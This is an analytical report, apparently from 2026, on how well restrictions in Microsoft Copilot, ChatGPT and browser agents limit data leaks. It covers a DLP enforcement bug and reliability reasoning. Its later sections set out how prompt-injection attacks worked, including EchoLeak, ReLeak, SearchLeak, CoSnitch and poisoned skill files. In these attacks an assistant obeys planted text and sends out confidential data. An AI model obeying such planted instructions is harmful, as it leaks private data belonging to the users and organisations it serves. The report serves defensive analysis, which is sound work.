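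Connected apps are the largest remaining opening in managed workspaces, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them there. If an administrator lets an email app send messages, an instruction in a cached page could lead ChatGPT to email the contract price to the attacker without any web browsing. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow actions that change something in an app unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. It considers reading from trusted apps less risky, but notes that these apps can still supply the sensitive data an attacker wants. In its February announcement, OpenAI called the restrictions deterministic, which seems accurate for live browsing. It does not make that claim for the whole product, and says that enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features could still let data out.

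### Limits on which sites a browser agent can read

A browser agent clicks and types on web pages for its user, so it can't rely on saved copies of those pages. It often works in a browser where the user is already logged in to email, a bank or a company system.

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one origin's pages from reading another's content. An origin is roughly one website, identified by its protocol, host name and port. An agent can undo this separation because it can read a page in one tab and type what it found into another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study last updated in April 2026, compared seven browsers with built-in agents and found that they differed widely in how their agents could interact with web content. In the least restrictive cases, a malicious website whose prompt injection succeeded could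 use the agent to steal content from another site.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits Chrome's agent to a list of permitted origins for each task. A component called a gating function decides which sites are relevant, and it never sees untrusted web content. In the full design, the agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. If the purchasing employee asks for a price comparison and an order, a comparison site could be read-only while only the supplier's shop is read-writable. Data that the agent has read can then go only to the shop.

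Chrome can enforce part of this before the model is involved. Many pages contain frames that load content from elsewhere, such as advertisements. If a frame's origin isn't on the allowed list, the browser still shows the frame to the user but doesn't send its content to the model. Chrome also checks every address the model generates and allows only known, public ones, because the model could otherwise put private data in an address.

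Customer reviews get through when the shop serves them from its own origin, as many shops do. Parker names user reviews as one of the places where injections appear, and Chrome relies on other layers to catch them, including a classifier that scans each page. The origin sets still limit the damage. A hostile review might lead the agent to buy the wrong item from the shop, but it should not lead the agent to open the employee's webmail, which is unrelated to the task.

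Chrome introduced a simpler version of this design in December 2025. It tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate category for sites that an agent may read but not act on. In *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, published in April, Bawa (2026) reported that the team was tuning its safeguards on real use after the launch of auto browse, Chrome's agent feature. This is evidence that work continued, but it doesn't establish that the two-set design is in use.

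Organisations can add their own limits. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies that let administrators allow or block particular addresses for auto browse. Google's pages conflict on whether employees can use the feature. As of May 2026, the help page listed it as unavailable to managed users, but Google states in a post for cloud customers that a policy can turn it on for eligible Workspace accounts.

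Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, restricts sites by category. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult sites and known sources of pirated content as blocked, and says that Claude asks for permission before opening a financial site. In March 2026, an Anthropic troubleshooting page still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked by default, so the company appears to have relaxed that rule during the year. Anthropic also admits that its lists probably miss some sites.

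These categories do little to keep out planted instructions, because most of the web is in neither blocked category. The permission request for financial sites protects the user's accounts but does not filter what Claude reads elsewhere. For untrusted text, Anthropic relies on classifiers and the user's caution. It advises people to avoid unfamiliar websites and those with content from unknown users, which would rule out most shops with reviews if followed strictly.

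An organisation's own list can be much tighter. Owners of business accounts can list the sites Claude may open, the sites it may never open, or both, and Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allow list. The same lists apply to the browser built into Claude's desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address there, the page still loads with a banner, but Claude's tools do not work on it. RCD aims for the same arrangement with SharePoint files. In organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health information, the extension is off at first. Even after an owner turns it on, Claude cannot open any site until the owner allows specific ones or changes the default.

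Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation, so allowing a site also lets in any untrusted content on the screen. If an employee wants help with a message and her inbox is open on an allowed webmail site, the visible subject line of an impostor's email enters the context along with that message.

### Letting outside text in as fixed values

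Blocking the supplier's emails prevents Copilot from reporting what the supplier agreed to. Some designs are meant to keep the useful facts from such emails but discard the original wording, which could contain an injection.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several arrangements in which a separate model reads the untrusted text. This model has no tools and no access to the organisation's secrets. In the strictest form, it can return only values in a fixed format.

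For the purchasing question, the software could give the reader each supplier email and a form with three fields: whether the email contains an offer (yes or no), the discount (a whole number from 0 to 100), and the delivery date (within the coming year). Ordinary code then checks the form and rejects any answer that doesn't fit these limits. The main model, which can read the contract and use tools, receives only the three values, not the email.

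The form has 2 × 101 × 365 = 73,730 possible completions, which amounts to about 16 bits of information, or two characters of plain text. That is too little for an attacker to spell out an instruction such as "put the contract price in an image address". If the designer adds a free-text field, such as "other comments", the attacker can write instructions again. Even a field for the supplier's name needs a list of permitted names, because otherwise the attacker could enter any sentence as the name.

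The attacker can still choose the values. An instruction in the email could make the reader report a discount of 40 per cent when the supplier offered 4, and 40 is a valid entry. The main model would then give the employee a false answer. If the company had programmed the assistant to place an order whenever a discount exceeded 30 per cent, the attacker could trigger the purchase without injecting any instructions into the main model. The fixed format protects the contract from theft, but someone still has to check the figures before the company spends money based on them.

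The form also discards legitimate details. If the supplier wrote that the discount applies only to orders placed before March, and the form has no field for conditions, the main model won't receive that condition.

A related design, the dual-LLM pattern, lets the reader model write longer text for the user. The reader model summarises the email, and the main model gets only a placeholder, such as "summary 1". The main model can then have ordinary code display summary 1 on the employee's screen. An instruction planted in the email can't reach the main model, which has the tools. It can still affect what the employee reads, for example by adding a false price or a request to telephone a certain number. The code that displays the summary also has to remove images and links, as with any other answer.

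Chrome applies part of this idea to actions. Parker describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which Google based partly on the dual-LLM pattern. The main model reads web pages and proposes each step, such as adding a shirt to a shopping cart. The critic receives information about the proposed step, but not the page's unfiltered content, and approves or rejects the step according to the user's goal. A hostile review on the page therefore can't reach the critic directly, but it can still influence which step the main model proposes. The critic would find it harder to recognise a harmful step that resembles the task, such as ordering the wrong size, than an unrelated one, such as visiting a bank.

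Context minimisation, another pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, removes text after the system has used it. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction meant to win a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query for current offers, then deletes the customer's message from the context. The instruction is therefore gone by the time the model writes its reply from the query's results.

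The customer can still influence which query the system runs, and so which offers come back. The results enter the context in full. If an attacker had put an instruction into the dealer's database, the model would read it while writing the reply, even if the customer's message had been deleted.

For an office assistant, the danger usually lies in the email that the search returns, not in the employee's question, so deleting the question would achieve nothing. The software would instead have to extract the facts it needs from the email and delete the email before the main model sees it. This again requires a separate reader, and someone has to design its form before knowing what employees will ask.

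## Do the restrictions hold when the enforcement code has a bug?

In January 2026, customers noticed that one of Copilot's DLP checks wasn't working. VentureBeat used the incident, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, to argue that RCD would keep working when the enforcement layer fails. But neither RCD nor a block on external email would have kept the exposed messages out of Copilot's answers, because neither applies to email that employees write themselves. The incident therefore can't confirm VentureBeat's claim. Whether the claim is true depends on how the controls work and how much code they share.

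### What happened in CW1226324

On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although a data loss prevention (DLP) policy should have prevented it. In a service advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, Office 365 for IT Pros reported. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

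The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* draws on a log of Microsoft's alerts. Microsoft identified the code issue and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. A week later, it changed the record to show that the problem began on 21 January. Copilot had therefore been using labelled messages for nearly two weeks before the repair started.

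The patch then took weeks to reach everyone. On 18 February, Microsoft said it was contacting "a subset" of affected users. TechInformed reported that by 20 February the fix had reached most affected environments, and Microsoft expected to finish by its next update on 24 February. Some customers may have been exposed for a month or more.

Customers could easily have missed the first alert. It described Copilot Chat as "improperly summarizing email messages", and that wording does not show that a DLP policy had failed. According to The Stack, the problem went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

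Tony Redmond, the lead author of Office 365 for IT Pros, tested the policy after the fix had reached his organisation. He sent a message labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of its sensitivity. The policy worked, but the search had still found the message. While the bug was active, only a working check could have stopped Copilot from summarising such a message once the search had found it.

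Microsoft left much of the incident unexplained. TechInformed notes that public copies of the incident record do not show when the defect entered the code, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the date of a faulty update or only of the first complaints, in which case the exposure began earlier. Microsoft also did not answer The Stack's questions about whether data had left any organisation or crossed boundaries inside one. Redmond called for a post-incident report explaining whether the error had always existed or came from a change, but Microsoft does not appear to have published one.

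In a statement to journalists, Microsoft said the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Microsoft also said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", that Copilot had not behaved as intended, and that it had deployed a "configuration update" worldwide for enterprise customers.

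The assurance about access is plausible, because the user had written the messages. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot presumably read whole threads in those folders, including incoming emails, which the user could normally read too. But the assurance doesn't address the DLP policy, which restricts Copilot rather than the user. The policies remained intact in the sense that they still existed, but Copilot did not apply them in two folders.

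### Where the fault probably lay

Labelled messages in the inbox apparently stayed protected, so the code that evaluates DLP rules was probably working in general. Copilot may have skipped that code for Sent Items and Drafts, or run it without the messages' labels. Both explanations are inferences, but each fits VentureBeat's report that the bug let labelled messages into Copilot's "retrieval set".

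The difference affects whether another DLP rule would have helped. If Copilot skipped the policy check for those folders, it would have skipped every rule. If the check ran but received no labels, a rule based on something else, such as the sender's domain, might still have worked.

### What each restriction would have done

RCD would not have protected any of the messages that leaked, because it applies to SharePoint sites and the messages were in mailboxes. VentureBeat may still be right that RCD doesn't depend on the enforcement point that failed. In the purchasing example, RCD would have kept the supplier contract hidden during the bug, but Copilot could still have repeated the company's price limit from the employee's labelled draft.

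The external-email control did not exist until months after the bug. It also would not have covered these messages, because it only excludes mail from outside senders and the employee had sent or drafted these herself. Asböck describes the control as a DLP policy that compliance administrators configure, so Copilot might have skipped it in those two folders along with the label rule.

Encryption would have given only partial protection. Bertram writes that a label which encrypts a file without granting EXTRACT, the right to copy text out of it, blocks summaries everywhere, including in places that a DLP rule does not reach. But Microsoft's encryption service treats whoever applies the encryption as the owner and always gives the owner every right, including EXTRACT. Microsoft states that Copilot can therefore always return content to that user. Sent Items and Drafts consist largely of messages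 that the user wrote, so an encrypting label would have stopped the recipients' assistants from summarising a message but not the sender's own.

If Outlook had already encrypted the message when Copilot searched for it, double key encryption would probably have protected the message despite the bug, because Microsoft lacks the customer's key. However, the customer has to run a key service, and Copilot will not work on the message even when the author has it open.

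The BlockContentAnalysisServices label setting would not have been a reliable substitute, because it leaves labelled content available to Copilot Chat, where the bug occurred. The only other sure protection was to keep the information out of email.

### How separate are RCD and DLP?

RCD and DLP can both protect a file in SharePoint. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends RCD as the main defence against leaks through Copilot, with DLP as a backup, and considers accidental disclosure unlikely when both are in place. The backup adds less protection if a single fault can disable both.

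Redmond has described the DLP mechanism in two different ways. In his article on how RCD works, he writes that DLP uses the same approach as the RCD flag. In an earlier Practical 365 article, *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, he writes that DLP detects an attempt to use a labelled document and removes Copilot's right to extract the content.

Copilot's behaviour fits the earlier account better. A file blocked by DLP can still appear as a citation, and Copilot found the Project Bunny message before it declined to reveal the contents. A file hidden by RCD should not appear at all. RCD therefore probably acts during the search, and DLP acts on the results. If so, some faults would affect only one of them. For example, a missing label would defeat the DLP rule but leave the RCD flag in place.

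Other faults could defeat both controls. Each relies on Microsoft's code to read a mark and withhold the item, and works only on routes where Microsoft has connected that code. A new Copilot feature that fetched files without checking either mark would bypass both. The Copilot Studio agent that listed a site's files by date had already bypassed RCD in this way.

DLP seems to share more with other content blocks than with RCD. Practical 365 reports that DLP, the content-analysis setting and a SharePoint policy that blocks downloads all work by removing the right to extract content. It found the same effect when an organisation blocks access from devices it does not manage. If Copilot's code stopped blocking content when that right is missing, all four controls could fail at once, even though they appear to be separate defences.

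Microsoft documents two cases in which Copilot can use content without the EXTRACT right. Copilot in Edge, Microsoft's browser, can refer to encrypted content in the active tab unless the organisation uses DLP in Edge. Copilot Chat can also return content from a file that someone encrypted separately from its label, even if the user only has permission to view it. Ordinary encryption therefore relies on software to respect a missing EXTRACT right once the text has been decrypted. Microsoft says Copilot checks for the right before it uses an encrypted file.

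Adding more DLP rules doesn't help if the code that enforces them fails. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a rule planned for January 2027 that would keep sensitive items out of answers from Cowork, an agent tool in Copilot, even if nobody had labelled them. The rule would help with missing labels, but not if Cowork failed to apply DLP rules, because it is a DLP rule itself.

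### How a shared cause weakens a second control

Suppose two controls protect the supplier contract, and each has a 0.01 probability of failing. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A shared fault would make that probability higher.

If a tenth of each control's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause has a probability of 0.001. Each control also has a 0.009 probability of failing on its own, so the probability that both do is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total probability that both controls fail is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times what it would be if their failures were independent.

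Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that share a cause. They can also use it to compare adding another control with separating the existing ones.

| Number of controls | Fraction of failures with a shared cause | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | Not applicable | 0.01 |
| Two | None | 0.0001 |
| Two | One tenth | 0.0011 |
| Three | One tenth | 0.0010 |
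| Two | One hundredth | 0.0002 |

Adding a third control with the same weakness barely changes the probability of a joint failure. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth makes a joint failure about five times less likely. These probabilities are illustrative, and Microsoft has not published failure rates for RCD or DLP. But the calculation suggests that an organisation with several label-based controls would gain more from adding one that works differently than from adding another label-based control.

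Having different teams write the controls does not guarantee that the controls will fail independently either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

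Even the least reliable program failed on fewer than one input in a hundred. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some parts of the problem, such as the geometry, were harder than others, so students who had not copied one another still made mistakes on the same cases.

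Copilot also has difficult cases, such as drafts, quoted threads, files from another organisation and agents that list files without searching. A team working on RCD and a team working on DLP could both overlook the same one. Their errors should overlap less than the students' did, because the students all solved the same problem, while RCD and DLP do different jobs. But RCD and DLP run on shared infrastructure, and a failure there could affect both. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that the two controls fail independently, but it can't be used to estimate beta for them.

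### Which restrictions need the least code to work?

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for secure design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and three of them help compare these restrictions.

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs for its job. Copilot normally searches with all the user's permissions, even for a question that needs only a few emails. RCD and the other limits on retrieval scope reduce that access, but apply the same limits to every question.

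A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in such a system tends to block people who should have access, and those people soon complain. A mistake in a system that allows everything except listed items tends to let material through, and people may not notice. RCD and DLP label rules are of this second kind, because both list exceptions to general access.

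Users have little reason to report a bug like CW1226324. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows that when a DLP rule blocks a document, Copilot tells the user that organisational policy kept some relevant content out of the answer. When the rule fails, the user gets a fuller answer and no such message.

DLP rules for Copilot in Office applications also used to miss files saved only on a laptop. According to Microsoft, the service looked up a file's label using its SharePoint or OneDrive address, which these files did not have. The April 2026 update fixed this by letting the Office application supply the label. A fail-safe design would have refused any file whose label it could not read, but it would also have made Copilot useless for many harmless files.

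Complete mediation means checking every access to every item. Channel Agent, an assistant for Teams channels, doesn't do this. According to Microsoft's documentation, a DLP policy can't stop it from summarising labelled files. The agent checks whether the person asking has the right to extract the text, but not whether everyone else in the channel may see it. CW1226324 looks like a smaller failure of the same kind, limited to two mail folders.

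Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that store the result of an earlier check, because that result must be updated whenever someone's authority changes. An RCD flag is such a stored result, so its slow updates on large sites are a risk.

Based on these principles, the table ranks the six restrictions by how much code must work correctly when the employee asks a question, from least to most. The order is an inference from how the designs work, and nobody appears to have tested all six against the same faults.

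| Restriction | What must work at the time of the request | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Source never connected | Nothing in the assistant | Nothing from the source, though copies elsewhere remain exposed |
| Separate index with its own credentials | The credential check on that index | Anything in the separate index |
| Permission withdrawn | The ordinary check on who may open a file | Files that the user may not open |
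| Index flag, such as RCD | The search must read the flag, and every route to the file must apply it | Hidden files that the user may open |
| Label check, such as a DLP rule | Software must find the label, match it to a rule and withhold the text | Labelled items that the user may open |
| Instruction to the model | The model must follow the instruction | Anything already in the context |

The ordinary permission check ranks above an RCD flag, although both run at the time of the request, because it refuses access by default and controls what people can open as well as what Copilot can find. A serious error in it would therefore be more likely to be noticed. Microsoft notes that Restricted Access Control blocks everyone outside the chosen groups, even people with a sharing link. Microsoft also says access controls held during CW1226324, although one incident can't establish how reliable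 they are.

An instruction such as "do not summarise confidential emails" is the weakest of these restrictions because the model already has the text and may not follow the instruction. The other restrictions are meant to keep the text from reaching the model.

Where encryption ranks depends on its type. Double key encryption belongs near the top, because nothing Copilot does can supply the customer's missing key. Encryption that withholds the EXTRACT right belongs with the label checks. Files on which the author sets individual permissions fall somewhere in between. Practical 365 reports that SharePoint can't interpret those permissions, so it leaves the text out of its index. The title stays searchable, and a title like "downsizing plan" reveals a good deal. Copilot can also use the text if a user with the EXTRACT right opens the file or names it directly in a prompt.

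Even when the label check works as designed, it does not protect data from some sources. Organisations can connect Copilot to outside systems through plugins and connectors, but Copilot Chat does not recognise labels or encryption on data that arrives this way. Microsoft notes that an administrator can disconnect these sources. If one of them holds confidential contracts, disconnecting it is much safer than relying on labels.

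The ranking is based on which parts have to work and doesn't account for how reliable each part is. A label check that engineers test every day could be more reliable than a separate index where staff often misfile documents. However, the ranking supports a limited version of VentureBeat's claim about RCD. RCD still depends on some enforcement code, but a hidden file can stay out of the context when a DLP rule fails, provided that the search still reads the flag and the assistant has no other route to the file.

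### The case for a control outside the vendor's platform

Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, argues that the deeper problem was that Microsoft supplied both the assistant and the controls on it. He compares this to a bank whose vault door, alarm and cameras all depend on one circuit breaker. He proposes a separate layer where an assistant must authenticate before reaching sensitive data, and which would limit the kinds of data it may process and keep its own record of access. Freestone is chief strategy officer at Kiteworks, which sells such a product, and the article recommends it by name.

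Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at AWS, similarly told The Stack that on a shared global platform, "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push." AWS competes with Microsoft and also runs a shared global platform, so the warning applies to AWS too.

The argument can still be right despite these commercial interests. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended minimising the mechanisms that all users share, because a fault in them can affect everyone. The calculation above also supports the argument, since Microsoft's code updates would not change an outside layer, which should therefore share fewer failures with Copilot.

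But Freestone overstates what happened. He writes that every control meant to prevent the problem, including access restrictions, was inside the platform, and that "everything broke". Microsoft says its access controls held, and the label rule seems to have kept working in other folders. Freestone also writes that organisations had no independent way to know and found out only when Microsoft told them, but customers were the first to report the bug.

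An outside layer could have stopped Copilot from reading the Sent Items and Drafts only if the customer had kept the messages outside Microsoft's cloud or encrypted them with a key that Microsoft did not hold. Copilot read them inside that cloud, and a separate gateway controls only the data that an assistant has to request through it. Few organisations would move all their email for this purpose, but moving a small set of contracts is realistic.

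An outside monitor would have had a similar problem. Microsoft's audit logs are meant to record which items Copilot used and what labels they had, so a customer could search them for labelled messages. But Microsoft produces those logs, and it is unclear whether they recorded the labels correctly during the bug. A gateway's records would be independent of Microsoft, but would cover only requests that passed through it.

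The outside gateway would also have bugs, and some could overlap with Microsoft's. If it used Microsoft's labels to decide what to release, an unlabelled contract would get past both systems. It would be more independent if it released only files on its own list. A faulty DLP check at Microsoft then could not expose the supplier contract, because Microsoft would not have a copy. But if the gateway released the contract to answer a question, the text would enter Copilot's context, and the gateway could no longer control how Copilot used it.

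## Do the restrictions hold against injected prompts?

The restrictions hold against an injected prompt only if the attack depends on a route or data that they cover. An injected prompt can take control of what the model does, but it can't override the restrictions, because ordinary code outside the model filters out external email and skips hidden SharePoint files. The attacker has to deliver the prompt by another route or take data that the model can still reach. Security researchers have demonstrated both against Copilot.

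### The lethal trifecta

An assistant can leak secrets to an outsider when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He argues that an attacker can easily exploit any assistant that has all three, because the model can't reliably identify who wrote each part of its context.

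Each restriction reduces one element of the trifecta. Blocking email from outside senders or limiting web domains reduces the untrusted content the assistant reads. Using RCD or a separate index, or leaving a source unconnected, reduces the private data it can reach. Blocking images and browsing only cached pages reduce the ways data can leave.

Removing any one element completely would stop the theft, but organisations rarely manage that. If they block outside email, injected prompts can still arrive through web pages and shared files, and the assistant can still read the mailbox after they hide one site.

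Willison is suspicious of products that claim to detect, say, 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each of 20 differently worded emails had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past a detector, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who can rehearse on their own copy of the product may need far fewer emails. Rewording an email does not help it pass a check on the sender's domain, because that check does not depend on the text.

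By June 2025, Willison had listed 14 earlier cases of such theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, with products from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic in between. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That stops the reported attack, but the assistant still reads strangers' text and private files together, so anyone who finds another route out can steal data again. Copilot closely followed this pattern between 2025 and 2026.

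### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, discovered the EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked. "Zero-click" means the victim did not have to open the email, click a link or approve anything.

The attacker sent an employee one email, which could have come from any address. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal material. The model followed the instruction in the email and put sensitive information into the URL of an image. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the information to the attacker's server.

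Microsoft's injection classifier should have stopped the email before it reached the model. It failed because the email was worded like guidance for its recipient. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard, though not impossible, to detect, because legitimate work email is full of instructions to its readers. The safeguards on links, images and source citations also failed.

Aim Labs wrote the email so that the assistant would retrieve it for questions on many workplace subjects, so the attacker didn't need to know what the employee would ask. This exploits the search by meaning that makes an office assistant useful, and it raises the chance that the email ends up in the context alongside valuable information.

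According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the context, including the earlier conversation, the items Copilot had fetched and details such as the user's name. The data exposed therefore depended partly on the employee's question. The context might hold the contract if she asked about the supplier, but little of interest if she asked about annual leave. If RCD had covered the contract site, the search should have excluded the contract, leaving the attacker with only the emails.

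Ravia calls the attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation leads the model to use data from inside it. He wants a separate term because a precise description of a flaw can lead to a precise defence. In a post with the same title, Willison replies that the pattern is not new and doesn't need its own term, because models have never been able to take account of where their text came from. Willison seems right about the cause, but Ravia's description suggests a useful rule for the software around the model, which can identify each item's source and could keep outside email and internal documents in separate contexts.

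*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed its fix in May, and both published on 11 June. Neither company knew of any customer who had lost data. The flaw is therefore good evidence that one outside email could defeat Copilot's defences, but it doesn't show how often criminals had tried to do so.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's research team became part of Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a return to the subject of EchoLeak.

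According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot. Each attack again began with one email that the employee did not need to open, and Microsoft's protections against injection again failed to stop it. The attacks differed in how the data left:

| Way out | What happened |
|---|---|
| An image in the answer | Copilot put the data in an image's address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing passed it to the attacker's server |
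| A generated document | Copilot created a file containing an address with the data in it, and Microsoft's background software then contacted that address |
| Copilot's tool for running code | The model ran a program that sent the data straight to an outside server |

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that the generated document could leak data after the chat had ended, because the file stayed in OneDrive or SharePoint until the background software processed it. According to the same article, Microsoft's documentation said the code tool blocked outgoing network traffic, so an administrator who relied on that documentation would have thought data could not leak this way.

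Restricting Markdown, as VentureBeat advised, might have stopped the image attack. It would probably not have stopped the other two, because neither needs the answer to display an image. Blocking the email would have stopped all three, because they all arrived through it.

ReLeak also put more data at risk than what Copilot had retrieved for the employee's question. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the instruction led Copilot to retrieve confidential information and then leak it, so a harmless question about annual leave could trigger a search for contracts. The attack could expose anything Copilot could retrieve with the employee's permissions. A limit on retrieval scope matters more in such an attack because it also applies to the searches the attacker causes.

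Cato said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Microsoft patched all three flaws, which is strong evidence that they were real. The company knew of no affected customers.

### Could an administrator have prevented these attacks?

Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation" of EchoLeak. If that were still true, blocking external email would not stop EchoLeak, the best-known attack it is meant to prevent.

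Aim Labs' claim was probably correct when it was made, at least for settings short of turning Copilot off, but Microsoft has changed the product since early 2025. Reddy and Gujral wrote later that year that Microsoft's patches "reportedly" added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in certain contexts. They do not name a setting, so this is weak evidence that customers had a usable control by then. The DLP condition for external email is much better documented, and by 29 August 2026 Asböck described it as available in preview.

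With that condition switched on, Copilot should have excluded the emails used in EchoLeak and ReLeak, because both came directly from an outside domain. This is an inference in both cases. Infosecurity Magazine's account of ReLeak mentions no test with outside email excluded, and Aim Labs could not have tested EchoLeak against a control that did not yet exist.

Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion about EchoLeak. They write that if an assistant never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, "EchoLeak fails by design." In a table of defences, however, they rate defaulting to internal sources as not stopping the final theft. They ran no experiments, so both claims rest on reasoning alone. The first is more convincing, because a model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives.

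Their own proposal is less strict than Microsoft's control. They would sort sources into levels of trust and require each answer to draw on only one level. Internal sources would be the default, and the user could ask for external ones. The purchasing employee could ask for a summary of the supplier's emails and, separately, about the contract. The impostor's email might distort the first answer, but the contract would not be in the same context. For this to work against ReLeak, the software would also have to stop the model from retrieving internal files while it was working on the emails. The employee could no longer ask whether the supplier's latest offer matches the contract.

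A restriction that was already on would have helped most before Microsoft patched the flaws. EchoLeak remained open for about four months after Aim Labs reported it. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft patched the last of them on 15 November, at least 87 days after learning of it. Customers did not know about the flaws during those periods, so they could not have acted against them specifically. Those in the preview who had turned on the external-email condition may still have been protected, if it worked as Microsoft described and nobody forwarded the email or quoted it in a reply.

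### Instructions that do not come by email

Other attacks on Microsoft's assistants delivered the instruction in ways that a rule about outside email would not have affected.

In SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, the instruction was in a link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot Enterprise that could take email messages, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* adds that the link led to a Microsoft domain, so an employee who checked the address before clicking would have seen a familiar name.

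The link contained a request to Copilot, and clicking it submitted the request as if the employee had typed it. An attacker could send the link by email. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains that the request was part of the web address, so Copilot did not have to read the email. Microsoft's external-email condition leaves the email in the inbox, where the employee can still open it and click the link.

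SearchLeak also gets around any defence that treats the user's request as trusted and retrieved text as suspect. Such a defence might mark outside text or give it to a separate model with no tools. In this attack, the hostile text reached Copilot as the user's request, although the employee had not written it, so there was no outside document to mark or isolate.

In August 2026, Varonis disclosed a related problem, which it called CoSnitch, in Microsoft's general Copilot chatbot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the chatbot explained why it declined requests, and these explanations helped the researchers find a way round its defences. A malicious link could then make Copilot send out information that the victim had shared in conversation with it. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, the attacker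 could reach those too.

CoSnitch could also start from a malicious web page. If the user asked Copilot to summarise it, the page could place an instruction in Copilot's permanent memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. Varonis warned that changing the user's password and ending all their sessions did not remove the instruction. Blocking the website later would not have removed it either. A rule about sources has to act before the assistant stores anything, because afterwards the assistant reads the instruction from its own memory, not from the blocked website.

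In a May 2026 demonstration involving Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks, the injected instruction was in a skill file that the user uploaded. This is harder to defend against than an instruction in an email. Developers can reasonably set a model to ignore every instruction in a stranger's message, but a skill file contains instructions for a particular kind of work, which the agent is supposed to follow. The organisation has to decide which skill files to trust before anyone uploads them.

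ITPro mentions academic work from 2024 on flaws in the retrieval systems behind Copilot that could lead to breaches of confidentiality. ConfusedPilot, from the same year, describes how someone who can add a document to a shared location inside an organisation can use its text to corrupt the assistant's answers. Suppose a contractor saves a false price list to the purchasing department's site, with a sentence telling the assistant to disregard older lists. A test for external senders would never examine the document, because it is stored internally.

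The table compares the six attacks. Its two right-hand columns are inferences from how the attacks and restrictions work, because no one has published a test of these attacks against either restriction. "Narrower retrieval" means hiding sensitive sites, as RCD does, or connecting fewer sources.

| Attack | Route of entry | Would blocking outside email have stopped it? | Would narrower retrieval have reduced the loss? |
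|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email from outside | Yes, if the email came directly from the outsider | Yes for files on hidden sites, no for emails and the earlier conversation |
| ReLeak (2026) | Email from outside | Yes, on the same condition | Yes for files on hidden sites, no for emails |
| SearchLeak (2026) | Link that the user clicks | No | Yes for files on hidden sites, no for emails and meetings |
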